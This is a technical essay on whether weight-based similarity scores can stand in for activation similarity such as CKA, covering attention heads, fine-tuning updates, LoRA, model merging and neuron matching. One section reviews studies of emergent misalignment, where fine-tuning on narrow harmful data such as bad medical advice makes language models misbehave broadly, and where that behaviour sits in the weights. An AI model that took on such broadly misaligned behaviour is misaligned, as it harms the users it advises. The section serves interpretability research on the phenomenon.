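| Measure applied to the weights | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
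| Linear CKA | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |
| Composition score, single matrices | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Composition score | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |

The projection kernel did best in all three models, each of which has fewer than a billion parameters. But the test is crude. It gives credit whenever a high-scoring pair contains heads with known roles, even if those heads aren't connected. It also counts heads outside this one circuit as errors, even if they do something important in other texts.

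A stricter test was whether two heads with the same role had similar weights. The projection kernel again ranked such pairs highest on average in GPT-2 small, but its score was 0.047. That is far above chance, since only about one pair in 700 shares a given role. Even so, most pairs in a list of the most similar heads would be false matches.

### Why Procrustes can't tell heads apart

CKA and Procrustes did surprisingly well in GPT-2 small, even though neither uses the information that makes this setting favorable. Yamagiwa and colleagues define Procrustes similarity by rotating the whole residual space to fit one head's weights to the other's. Let $W$ and $W'$ be two heads' weights, with 768 rows for the stream and 64 columns for the head. If the columns of each matrix are orthonormal, both squared norms in the Procrustes formula are 64. The product $W'W^{\top}$ has 64 singular values equal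 to 1, so its nuclear norm is also 64, and the squared distance is $64+64-128=0$. The distance is 0 whether the heads read the same subspace or perpendicular ones, because some rotation of the stream always maps one set of 64 perpendicular unit vectors onto the other. The projection kernel for the same two heads can range from 0 to 64.

Real heads don't have exactly orthonormal weights, so their Procrustes scores vary, but only with their singular values and the way each head arranges its internal coordinates. The scores don't depend on which directions of the stream the heads use. The version of CKA in this comparison also ignores those directions, because it treats the head's 64 internal coordinates as the examples and the 768 stream coordinates as the features, and rotating the features doesn't change CKA.

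Nearly all pairs of matrices therefore scored high on both measures. Pairs of the same type averaged 0.88 for Procrustes and 0.81 for CKA. Random matrices of this shape would have a CKA of about 0.92, so 0.81 is not evidence of similarity.

Both measures probably did well in GPT-2 small because their strongest links were concentrated in late layers, where many of the heads with known roles happen to be. Of CKA's 60 strongest links, 22 connected two such heads, compared with 18 for the projection kernel and 3 for the composition score, even though CKA can't detect whether one head writes where another reads. In the other two models, both measures did much worse than the projection kernel. They were also close to chance at recognizing pairs of heads with the same role.

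Rotating the stream is reasonable for two separately trained networks, whose coordinates have no natural correspondence. Within one model, it throws that correspondence away.

### Weighting the overlap by real activations

The projection kernel weights every direction in the stream equally. Bushnaq and colleagues tested an alternative on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, whose heads are 128 wide and share a 768-wide stream. They asked whether several heads in the second attention layer, which all attend to recent tokens, carry forward the same information.

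For each head, they combined the value and output matrices into $W=W_OW_V$. They then found the principal components of the real activations and scaled $W$ along each component by how much the data vary in that direction. The matrix $W^{\top}W$ describes what the head reads, and $WW^{\top}$ describes what it writes. They compared heads by the cosine between these matrices. For reading, this cosine is the weight score.

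This is the rescaling by $S^{1/2}$ described earlier, up to a rotation that doesn't affect the score. Heads in the same layer receive the same inputs, so the weighted reading score is exactly the linear CKA between what the two heads would output for each token before attention mixes the tokens. The unweighted score is a substitute for this CKA that requires no data.

Weighting also changes the chance level, which is 0.1427 for unweighted scores. Bushnaq and colleagues had no formula for the weighted case and simulated it, but extending their unweighted approximation gives a rough one:

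$$\frac{k}{k+1+r},\qquad r=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}S)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(S^2)}.$$

Here $k$ is the width of a head and $r$ is the effective number of directions in which the inputs vary. Isotropic inputs have $r=768$, which again gives a chance level of 0.143. If the inputs effectively varied in only 50 directions, the chance level would be 0.72, and with 10 directions it would be 0.92. A weighted score of 0.7 may therefore indicate no more similarity than an unweighted score of 0.14.

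Most of the weighted scores were close to the appropriate chance level. The heads' reading subspaces were about as similar as random ones or slightly less similar, and their writing subspaces were about as similar or slightly more. The reading subspace of the head that attends most consistently to the previous token overlapped with those of two other heads at about the chance level, and much less with the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues tentatively conclude that the heads mostly gather different information. They found similar results for heads that attend to earlier punctuation and line breaks, using only the tokens where that behavior was active, except that the writing subspaces overlapped somewhat more than chance.

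Calling the reading scores "slightly less than random" may be too strong. The random baseline uses single matrices with the shape of a value matrix, while the real scores come from a product of two matrices. By a rough calculation, the unweighted chance level for such a product is 0.125 rather than 0.143, and the weighted level would also be a little lower. This mismatch could explain part of the apparent shortfall.

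The experiment doesn't settle how much the weighting matters. Bushnaq and colleagues' unweighted scores compare the whole matrices $W$, including which input direction each head maps to which output direction. These scores were also near chance, except for one pair of heads that was more similar than expected, although the weighted scores showed the same two heads writing to quite different subspaces. An unweighted reading score for the same heads would have directly tested whether weights alone can stand in for activation CKA, and would have required only the matrices they had already computed.

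## Comparing models fine-tuned from the same starting weights

Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with their neurons in the same order. Fine-tuning rarely changes the weights enough to reorder the neurons, so comparing the models' weights or singular vectors requires no alignment. But the shared starting weights make the models look alike regardless of what they learned during fine-tuning.

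Suppose two fine-tuned matrices each consist of the starting matrix $W$ plus an update that is perpendicular to $W$ and $\varepsilon$ times as long. If the cosine between the two updates is $c$, the cosine between the two fine-tuned matrices is

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon^2c}{1+\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the cosine between the full weights is 1 for identical updates, 0.990 for unrelated updates and 0.980 for exactly opposite updates. Similarity between the updates therefore has to be measured separately.

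### How alike the full weights are

An update 10% as large as the weights is realistic for instruction tuning. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compared seven released language models with their instruction-tuned versions. The updates were 1% to 13% as large as the weights, and the cosine between the two sets of weights was at least 0.99. Specialist models for code and mathematics, which had trained for much longer, had updates 89% to 156% as large as the weights, and their cosines with the base models were only 0.20 to 0.60.

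A high cosine with the base model does not guarantee that a model still works. Altaf added random noise to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the real instruction-tuning update in every matrix. The noisy model's cosine with the base model must be about 0.99, the same as the real instruction-tuned model's, but its GSM8K mathematics score fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%.

DOCS scores have the same limitation. Min and Wang interpret the scores above 0.7 between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Yi-1.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 as a sign that the models largely keep the same foundational knowledge. By the arithmetic above, the noisy Qwen model would score about 0.99 against its base. A score near 0.7 would be low for a fine-tuned model, since a typical neuron's update would have to be about as long as its original weight vector.

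Min and Wang also tested whether DOCS can distinguish a related model from an unrelated one. They compared the feed-forward matrices of the base Llama 3.1 8B with those of its instruction-tuned version and a randomly initialized copy, then divided the similarity score for the tuned version by the score for the random copy. This ratio was about ten times higher for DOCS than for CKA or SVCCA.

Chance levels alone could produce a gap of that size between DOCS and CKA. Chance is about 0.06 for DOCS and 0.78 for CKA, so related models that score close to 1 score about 16 times chance on DOCS and 1.3 times chance on CKA, however well either measure works. The random copy also differs from the other two models in starting weights and training. A separately trained model of the same design would have been a better control, because it has learned from data but doesn't share the starting weights.

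### Principal subspaces before and after fine-tuning

In *CERSA*, Ge, Geng and colleagues (2026) propose a memory-saving fine-tuning method that updates a model only within its main singular directions. To justify this, they checked how far ordinary fine-tuning moves those directions. They fully fine-tuned ViT-Large, an image model, on eight datasets. For each query, key and value matrix, they kept enough singular vectors to hold 95% of the energy and calculated the overlap between the subspaces before and after fine-tuning. The overlap was above 99.5% for every dataset, for both the input and the output directions.

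Ge and colleagues give no chance level, but their parameter counts imply that these subspaces had about 380 of the 1,024 possible dimensions. Random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 0.37, so the result is far above chance.

An overlap of 99.5% across 380 dimensions still leaves room for important changes. It means that the squared sines of the principal angles add up to 1.9. If fine-tuning had replaced one of the 380 directions with an entirely new one, the overlap would still be 99.7%. Ge and colleagues partly address this by checking three layers after fine-tuning on the image dataset CIFAR-10. The overlap stayed between 90% and 99.99% for every number of top singular vectors they compared.

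### When same-index comparisons mislead

*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appears to find the opposite. The researchers fully fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on commonsense reasoning questions and examined attention and feed-forward matrices from randomly chosen layers. After fine-tuning, the top singular vectors were nearly orthogonal to the original ones, while the lower ones remained similar. The top singular values had grown, and the others had barely changed. They conclude that fine-tuning adds new knowledge in a small number of reoriented directions.

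The two studies used different kinds of models and data, but also different measures. Ge and colleagues compared whole subspaces. Si and colleagues compared vectors with the same index: the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on. This can make a small change look dramatic when two singular values are close together. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries gives

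$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0\\0&1.00\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.01\\0.01&1.00\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular vectors turn by an angle $\theta$ with $\tan2\theta=2(0.01)/(1.01-1.00)=2$, or about 32 degrees, even though the change is only 1% of the size of the matrix. The angle depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between the singular values. The plane that the two vectors span stays the same.

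But close singular values probably don't explain the result for LLaMA3-8B. In trained weight matrices, the gaps are usually widest between the largest singular values and much narrower between the smaller ones. Small changes to the weights should therefore alter the lower singular vectors first, but Si and colleagues found the reverse.

A change in the order of the singular values fits their pattern better. For example, a diagonal matrix might have entries 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and fine-tuning might raise the fifth entry from 6 to 11. The fifth singular direction then becomes the first, and the four above it each move down one place. The top five same-index cosines are now 0, while the bottom five are still 1. The largest singular value has also grown, from 10 to 11. The top five directions still span the same subspace, so the overlap between the top-five subspaces before and after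 fine-tuning is 1.

Both findings could therefore be true of the same model. Measuring the overlap of the top 5, 10 or 50 directions in LLaMA3-8B would show whether fine-tuning added new directions or only reordered the old ones.

### New directions and forgetting

LoRA seems to introduce new dominant directions that full fine-tuning does not. This is how Altaf summarizes the result of *LoRA vs Full Fine-Tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence*, in which Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of pretrained and fine-tuned weights. Ge and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that these "intruder dimensions" make a model worse at tasks it had already learned.

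If that is right, the weights contain a useful warning sign that subspace overlap can easily fail to reveal. One intruder among the top 10 directions lowers the overlap to 0.9, but one among the top 380 lowers it only to 0.997. Checking how much of each new singular vector lies inside the old subspace would find the intruder in either case.

Forgetting can also happen without any large change in the main subspaces. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned models on one of four image datasets and tested them on the other three. On average, the models lost 17.8% of their original accuracy with full fine-tuning and 2.3% with LoRA. These four datasets are among the eight for which full fine-tuning had left the subspaces more than 99.5% the same, though linking the two results assumes that the forgetting test also used ViT-Large. LoRA caused much less forgetting than full fine-tuning here, so intruder dimensions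 can't be the main cause of forgetting in general.

### How alike the weight updates are

Subtracting the starting weights from a fine-tuned model's weights leaves only the update made by fine-tuning. Altaf did this for two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, after fully fine-tuning each on instructions, Wikipedia articles or Python code, with roughly equal numbers of tokens. A further run used Wikipedia articles with their words in random order. For each pair of updates, Altaf measured the overlap between their top 16 left singular vectors, which are the main directions in which an update changes a layer's output. The table also includes the plain cosine between the updates.

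| Updates compared | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Cosine, SmolLM2 | Overlap, Qwen2.5 | Cosine, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.51 | 0.420 | 0.32 | 0.189 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.49 | 0.329 | 0.30 | 0.080 |
| Code, two seeds | 0.34 | 0.337 | 0.26 | 0.083 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.13 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 0.006 |
| Instructions and code | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
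| Wikipedia, normal and scrambled | 0.18 | 0.100 | 0.21 | 0.068 |
| Random subspaces | 0.02 | | 0.04 | |

On SmolLM2, two runs on the same kind of data overlap about three to four times as much as two runs on different kinds. The effect of the seed alone is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because Altaf's second runs also used a new sample of the data. The two Wikipedia runs on Qwen2.5 shared only 1% of their training examples.

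Runs on different data still overlap by five or six times the random level, although the cosines between their updates are almost 0. Altaf concludes that this overlap comes from directions that fine-tuning uses in general, not from agreement between the updates. The random level is therefore too easy a baseline. An overlap of 0.12 on SmolLM2 shows only that both models were fine-tuned. Overlap separates different datasets from different seeds much less clearly on Qwen2.5, where runs on different datasets overlap by 0.20 to 0.22 and runs with different seeds by 0.26 to 0.32.

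The top 16 directions also make up only a small part of an update. In Qwen2.5, the strongest direction holds 4.2% of the instruction-tuning update's energy, compared with 0.6% for noise, but more than half of all directions are needed to reach 90%.

#### Checking that the update is real

Rounding also complicates comparisons of released models. Many developers store weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which can erase small changes. In Altaf's first runs, which kept the weights in bf16 during training, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. In the released OLMo 2 1B, only 13% of the directions in the preference-training update and 3% of those in the reinforcement-learning update are stronger than rounding alone could produce. A low overlap between two such updates might therefore reflect rounding more than training.

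The other problem is subtracting the wrong starting weights. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B was trained from a checkpoint that the developers published separately, and its weights have a cosine of 0.00 with those of the main released base version. Subtracting the main base version still gives a difference that looks like a normal update. Its stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one, here as a fraction of the maximum) is 0.077, against 0.080 for the real update and 0.336 for noise. Computing the cosine between the two models' full weights is a quick way to catch the mistake.

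#### Preference training with swapped labels

One of Altaf's experiments compares updates that taught the model different things. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. Altaf ran DPO twice on Qwen2.5, then ran a control that swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, leaving no overall preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the two normal models favored the better answer 65% and 74% of the time, while the control favored it 51% of the time, which is close to guessing.

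The subspace overlap did not show this difference. It was 0.28 between the two normal runs and 0.27 between the first normal run and the control. One reason is that an update and its negative have the same singular subspaces, even though they push the model in opposite directions.

The cosine, which keeps the sign, did better. It was 0.084 between the normal runs, 0.040 between the first normal run and the control, and 0.001 between the second normal run and the control. The first normal run and the control used the same pairs of answers, which probably explains why their cosine was above 0. This is only one control on one model, but it clearly shows that two updates can use similar directions and produce different behavior.

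### A nearly constant angle between seeds

In the earlier paper *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned the image model CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Within each layer, all the updates to the starting weights had almost the same length, and every pair of updates formed almost the same angle.

They explain this by treating each update as a shared part $\mu$ plus an individual part that behaves like random noise. In a space with many dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and to $\mu$, so the dot product of two updates is just $\|\mu\|^2$. If each update has length $\ell$, then

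$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\ell^2},$$

which means that the cosine is the fraction of each update's squared length that all the seeds share. A cosine of 0.42, as in the SmolLM2 instruction runs, would mean that 42% is shared and the rest is specific to the run.

The individual part seems to matter little for accuracy. The 50 fine-tuned models had a mean accuracy of 79.7% on ImageNet, and a single model made by averaging their weights reached 80.6%. Jang and colleagues also added random noise with the same spread as the real models to the averaged weights, and got comparable accuracy.

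The cosine is almost identical for all 1,225 pairs of the 50 models. If some pairs have more similar activations than others, this weight score can't be used to identify them.

### Weight scores and CKA on the same fine-tuned pairs

Testing whether similar updates go with similar activations requires measuring both on the same models. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* for several methods of teaching mathematics to Qwen3-4B. With each method, they trained LoRA updates on the attention matrices using the same teacher-written solutions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates every solution. RFT imitates only the correct ones, and RIFT gives incorrect ones less weight. DFT weights each token by the probability the model gives it. Offline GRPO weights each solution by how it compares with others for the same problem, and DPO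 learns from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

They calculated the CKA between the models' hidden states on 100 GSM8K problems. The table shows the pairs for which they describe both scores.

| Pair | Cosine between updates | CKA between hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| SFT and RIFT | 0.97 | above 0.99 at every layer |
| SFT and Offline GRPO | about 0.74 | about 0.85 in the final layer |
| DPO with Offline GRPO or DFT | at most 0.13 | from about 0.93 in early layers to about 0.45 from layer 25 |

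Nikolich and colleagues say that CKA confirms their results from the weights, and it does rank the pairs in the same order. But there are few pairs, and the lowest scores all involve DPO, which used a learning rate ten times smaller and about 40 times fewer training examples. They found that changing the learning rate tenfold was enough to reduce the cosine between two SFT updates to about 0.55.

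The smallest principal angle between the top 10 output directions of the SFT and DPO updates had a median of 55 degrees, compared with around 80 degrees expected for random subspaces in a space of a few thousand dimensions. So the two updates write to some of the same directions, even though the cosine between them is only about 0.06.

#### Small updates

The cosine ignores the length of an update, which could be a serious problem for predicting CKA. The SFT update has length 2.84, and the DPO update is about one-thirteenth as long. Nikolich and colleagues also trained a model with online GRPO, which learns from solutions the model writes during training, and that update has length 0.30. The online GRPO and DPO updates are nearly perpendicular, but they are only about 0.37 apart because both are short. The SFT and RIFT updates are about 0.78 apart, even though their cosine is 0.97.

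Changes in behavior follow the distance here. The original model scored 94.0% on GSM8K, DPO 94.2% and online GRPO 93.7%, while SFT fell to 87.6%. DPO and online GRPO may therefore have a high CKA with each other despite the low cosine, because neither has moved far from the starting model, but Nikolich and colleagues don't report that comparison. In the linearized models described earlier, the distance between updates, not their cosine, also equals the distance between functions.

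#### Random starting points inside LoRA

A second result is even stronger evidence against using the cosine as a substitute for CKA. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated SFT with a different random seed, the cosine between the two updates was between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. The lower figure is about the same as the cosine between the SFT and DPO updates. But the two SFT runs had reached essentially the same solution, since a model with weights halfway between theirs performed almost as well as either one.

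The cause is the way LoRA begins. In the product $\Delta W=BA$ that forms the update, $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts with $r$ random rows. Suppose that the training signal for the full matrix is $G=uv^{\top}$, with output direction $u$ and input direction $v$. A small first step of size $\eta$ changes $B$ to $-\eta GA^{\top}$, which gives

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,u\,(A^{\top}Av)^{\top}.$$

The output direction is $u$ for every seed. The input direction is roughly the projection of $v$ onto the random subspace spanned by the rows of $A$. With $r$ rows and $m$ inputs, the expected cosine between two seeds' input directions is about $r/m$, which is around 0.01 for 32 rows and a few thousand inputs.

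The measurements support this, with the leading output directions having a cosine of 0.99 across seeds and the leading input directions only 0.07. At higher learning rates, $A$ moves further from its starting point and the updates become more alike. LoRA models with different seeds therefore share the same starting weights but start with different values of $A$. Comparing only their output directions avoids this problem.

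The same effect probably inflates some of the similarities between methods. All the main comparisons used one seed, and so the same random $A$, and Nikolich and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why SFT, RFT and RIFT look so alike.

#### Other studies that measure both

*When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) reports a disagreement between weight similarity and activation similarity among models pretrained on different synthetic databases. Each CKA score uses about 20,000 activations. Two of the models, PluRel and RDB-PFN, are relatively close in their weights, but RDB-PFN has the most unusual activations in the later layers. The highest late-layer CKA, 0.824, is between GRDM and RelDiff. If these models don't share starting weights, the disagreement is unsurprising, because distances between their weights would depend on the arbitrary order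 of their neurons.

*TLDChoiceNet* (2026), a paper on choosing a pretraining dataset, finds that weight change and CKA agree. When the pretraining dataset resembled the final task, fine-tuning moved the weights less, and CKA between the original and fine-tuned models stayed higher. Both measures may simply reflect how much the model had left to learn.

None of these studies reports a correlation between a weight score and CKA across many pairs of fine-tuned models. Nikolich and colleagues have released their trained updates, which could be used for a modest but useful test of this correlation. Their eight training methods would give 28 pairs, and including different seeds and learning rates would add more.

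### Predicting whether models can be merged

Research on model merging provides indirect evidence. Merging combines the updates of several fine-tuned models into one model intended to do all their tasks. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) tests how well various scores predict the merged model's accuracy relative to that of the separate models, using 190 pairs of tasks. The table shows the Pearson correlations for five merging methods.

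| Merging method | Cosine between updates | Distance between updates | Cosine between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.015 | −0.079 | 0.146 |
| Weight averaging | 0.030 | −0.079 | 0.366 |
| TSV | 0.082 | −0.211 | 0.521 |
| TIES | −0.001 | −0.069 | 0.030 |
| DARE | 0.039 | −0.111 | 0.372 |

The cosine between updates is almost useless for this purpose, and the distance between them is only slightly better. Activation similarity is clearly more informative for three of the five methods. Subspace overlap is inconsistent, since overlap between the weakest singular directions is among the best predictors for TIES but nearly useless for DARE and weight averaging.

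It would be tempting to conclude that weight similarity and activation similarity are unrelated, but the figures don't imply this. Two scores can be closely correlated and still differ in how well they predict a third quantity. If one score has a correlation of 0.082 with merging success and another has 0.521, the correlation between the two can be no higher than

$$0.082\times0.521+\sqrt{(1-0.082^2)(1-0.521^2)}\approx0.89.$$

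So the merging results rule out near-perfect agreement between the update cosine and the activation cosine for these 190 pairs, but the two could still be strongly correlated. The results also show that the update cosine captures little of the part of activation similarity that matters for merging.

### Models that became broadly misaligned

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Several different datasets cause it, so it is a good case for testing whether weight updates with similar effects share a subspace. Arturi and colleagues studied this question in a 2025 workshop paper. Other studies have looked at where in the network the relevant weights are.

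*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identifies the weights to remove for three of these datasets: bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. In all three models tested, these sets of weights overlapped more with one another than with a set found the same way for trivia questions. This suggests a shared location, but trivia also differs from advice in format and subject, which could explain the result without harmfulness. Even if the location is shared, two updates can change the same weights in opposite directions.

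*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads by their connection to a misalignment direction, which it estimates from the activations of each fine-tuned model. Three of the five top-ranked heads were the same in every model. Shared starting weights could explain some of this overlap, because those heads may already have been well placed to influence that direction before fine-tuning.

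An experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* suggests that constraining weight updates during fine-tuning can have a different effect from constraining activations. Removing a particular subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the misalignment rate at 27.5%, almost the same as with no intervention. Removing the first subspace from the weight gradients, which set the direction of training, also had no effect.

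A likely explanation is that the pretrained weights can already write to this subspace. Fine-tuning then only has to change the signals that reach those weights, which it can do through updates that lie outside the subspace. If so, two models could come to rely on the same activation directions even if their weight updates don't share those directions.

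## Comparing networks trained separately

Truong and Phan (2026) point out in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* that two separately trained networks have no neuron order in common. We therefore have to align the networks before comparing their weights. If the alignment requires running both networks on data, the comparison is no longer data-free, even if the final score is computed from weights.

### Matching neurons by weights or by activations

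Researchers usually test an alignment by averaging the two networks' weights. Suppose a small network copies two inputs to two outputs through two hidden neurons, so that both of its weight matrices are the identity. Swapping the hidden neurons gives a second network that computes the same thing:

$$W_1=W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\; W_1'=W_2'=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

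Averaging these networks makes every weight 0.5, so both outputs equal the mean of the two inputs. The averaged network loses the difference between the inputs, although both original networks copy them perfectly. Swapping the neurons back before averaging prevents this loss.

The loss barrier measures this damage. For networks $A$ and $B$ with loss $\ell$, it is the largest value, over mixing proportions $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, of

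$$\ell(\alpha A+(1-\alpha)B)-\alpha\,\ell(A)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(B).$$

The maximum is usually near the halfway point. A barrier close to 0 means mixtures of the two networks work about as well as the originals. The error barrier is the same quantity calculated from the percentage of wrong answers.

Weight matching looks for the neuron order that brings $B$'s weights as close as possible to $A$'s. In *Git Re-Basin* (2023), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa do this one layer at a time:

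1. Start from any neuron order for $B$, such as the existing one.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of the others fixed. For every neuron in $A$ and every neuron in $B$, take the dot product of their incoming weights and add the dot product of their outgoing weights.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Standard algorithms solve this "assignment problem" exactly and quickly.
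4. Reorder the layer, move to another one, and repeat until no layer changes.

Activation matching runs both networks on the same training inputs and pairs neurons to minimize the total squared distance between their activations. A neuron's activations don't depend on how the other layers are ordered, so matching each layer requires solving only one assignment problem.

The two methods are related by the input covariance $S$. If two linear neurons with incoming weights $a$ and $b$ receive the same centered inputs, the average squared difference between their activations is

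$$(a-b)^{\top}S\,(a-b).$$

With isotropic inputs, this is proportional to the squared distance between the weights. Matching units by their incoming weights is therefore equivalent to matching them by their activations, under the same assumption that makes the weight score equal CKA.

Weight matching can fail for the same reason. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 carry nearly the same signal, as do inputs 3 and 4. Network $A$ has one neuron that reads input 1 and another that reads input 3, while $B$'s neurons read inputs 2 and 4. Every dot product between $A$'s and $B$'s incoming weights is 0, so these products don't favor either pairing, whereas the activations would identify the right one. Weight matching could still succeed here because it also uses outgoing weights, which would agree if the next layers use the corresponding neurons in the same way.

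### Where weight matching works and where it fails

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on fully connected and convolutional image networks. Its main experiments used VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The error barrier between two separately trained networks was around 70%. Using either method to reorder one of them at the end of training reduced the barrier to 3–8%.

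For wide, fully trained networks, weight matching worked as well as activation matching. This is encouraging for weight-only comparison because the weights were enough to work out which neurons correspond, even in networks with no shared ancestry.

The methods gave different results earlier in training. Sharma and colleagues applied the reordering they had found at the end of training to copies of the same networks saved at earlier epochs. The barrier stayed between 3% and 8%, so a good reordering existed all along. But weight matching run directly on the early copies failed to find one before about epoch 80.

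The correspondence between neurons seems to be settled long before then. In another experiment, they restarted training from saved copies of both networks, with the training images in a new order. When they restarted from about epoch 5 or later, the reordering found for the original pair also aligned the retrained pair.

Weight matching probably fails early in training because it relies on large weights, which take time to develop. Deleting a network's smallest weights before matching made no difference, but deleting weights at random made the match worse. Matching worked earlier in training for layers near the input than for deeper layers.

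Pruned networks caused a similar failure. Sharma and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights and retrained. Weight matching on the pruned networks gave a higher barrier than reusing the reordering found for the unpruned networks. Small weights contribute little to the match, so removing them may not fully explain the failure. Retraining could also have changed the large weights that the method depends on.

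The neuron correspondence found by weight matching is useful for pruning as well as averaging. Pruning produces a mask that records which weights to keep. Sharma and colleagues reordered the neurons of a second network to match the first, then pruned it with the first network's mask. After retraining, the second network reached its full accuracy with as little as 7% of its weights. Without the reordering, the mask did not preserve accuracy at any level of pruning.

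Activation matching was more reliable overall, although neither method was better in every case. The comparison doesn't show whether weights can predict activation similarity. A low barrier means the alignment is good enough for averaging, but pairs with closer weights after alignment may not have a higher CKA. Testing this would require aligning many pairs by weights alone, scoring how close the aligned weights are, and comparing those scores with CKA.

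#### Aligning more than two networks

A collection of networks is harder to align than a pair. Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, $A$, $B$ and $C$, reordered the neurons of $A$ and $B$ to match $C$, and then measured the barrier between $A$ and $B$. The barrier was much higher than when they matched $A$ to $B$ directly, though it fell as the networks became wider. They suspect that a single neuron order could work for a whole collection of sufficiently wide networks. At ordinary widths, these methods don't find one, which is a problem for any claim that many separately trained networks share the same weight directions.

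#### Transformers

The tie between the two methods may not hold for transformers, which these experiments did not include. Transformers have additional symmetries in their residual streams and attention heads, so reordering neurons isn't enough to align them. A data-free method would also have to find one rotation of the residual stream that fits every layer.

### Fixing the neuron order before training

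Researchers can fix the neuron order before training instead of searching for it afterward. In *Breaking Random-Init Symmetry*, Al Ammiri proposes starting weights that assign each neuron a role by its position. The first layer contains fixed, non-random rows. Each middle layer starts as the identity matrix plus a little random noise, so it initially passes each signal on at the same position. The output layer starts with small random weights.

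Al Ammiri tested this on four regression tasks and on a small convolutional network for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two networks trained from different seeds ended up close together in weight space. Pairs with He initialization, a standard random start for ReLU networks, ended up about ten times further apart. Git Re-Basin found no better neuron order for the close pairs and left them unchanged, but it reordered the neurons in the He-initialized pairs.

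This is good evidence that the arbitrary neuron order accounts for much of the distance between ordinary networks, but weaker evidence that training brings networks together. The new networks differ in their seeds, but their starting weights are nearly the same by design, so they resemble models fine-tuned from a common starting point. They could end up close because they didn't move far from where they started. As with fine-tuned models, subtracting the starting weights and comparing the updates would help show whether this or training explains their closeness.

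### Rainbow networks

Matching assumes that each neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and treats each neuron's incoming weights as a random draw from a distribution that training has shaped. Two networks contain different draws, so no reordering of neurons makes them identical, but averages over their neurons should agree if the layers are wide.

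One such average is the dot product between a layer's activations for two inputs $x$ and $x'$. In a layer with $p$ neurons, weight vectors $w_i$ and nonlinear function $\sigma$, it is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x').$$

As $p$ grows, the dot products between activations approach the same values in both networks. Two sets of activations with the same dot products differ only by a rotation or reflection, so one network's activations are roughly the other's multiplied by an orthogonal matrix $R$.

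The next layer reads these rotated activations, so its weights have to rotate too. Let $C=W^{\top}W/p$ be the weight covariance of the next layer in the first network, where $p$ is now that layer's width, and let $C'$ be the same matrix for the second network. The rainbow model predicts that

$$C\approx R\,C'R^{\top}.$$

$C$ is proportional to the matrix $W^{\top}W$ in the weight score. In wide networks that follow the model, the weight score should therefore approach 1 after the rotation, even though the individual neurons differ. Guth and colleagues trained convolutional networks from different random starts and found that the activations and weight covariances became closer, up to rotation, as width increased.

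#### The rotation comes from activations

Guth and colleagues find $R$ by solving an orthogonal Procrustes problem on activations, which requires running the networks on data. The agreement between weight covariances is therefore evidence for weight-only comparison only in the first layer, where both networks receive the same pixels and no rotation is needed.

The agreement is still a substantive finding about weights, because fitting the rotation doesn't guarantee it. The rotation is fitted to one layer's activations, while the weights being compared belong to the next layer. Fitting the rotation to the weight covariances themselves would have made the test far too easy, because any two covariances with the same eigenvalues can be rotated into perfect agreement.

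A data-free version is conceivable. For linear layers with isotropic inputs, the Procrustes rotation between two layers' activations depends only on the product of their weight matrices, $WW'^{\top}$. One could therefore align the first layers by their weights, use that rotation to align the inputs of the second layers, and repeat this for each later layer. However, errors would accumulate with depth, and hidden activations are rarely isotropic.

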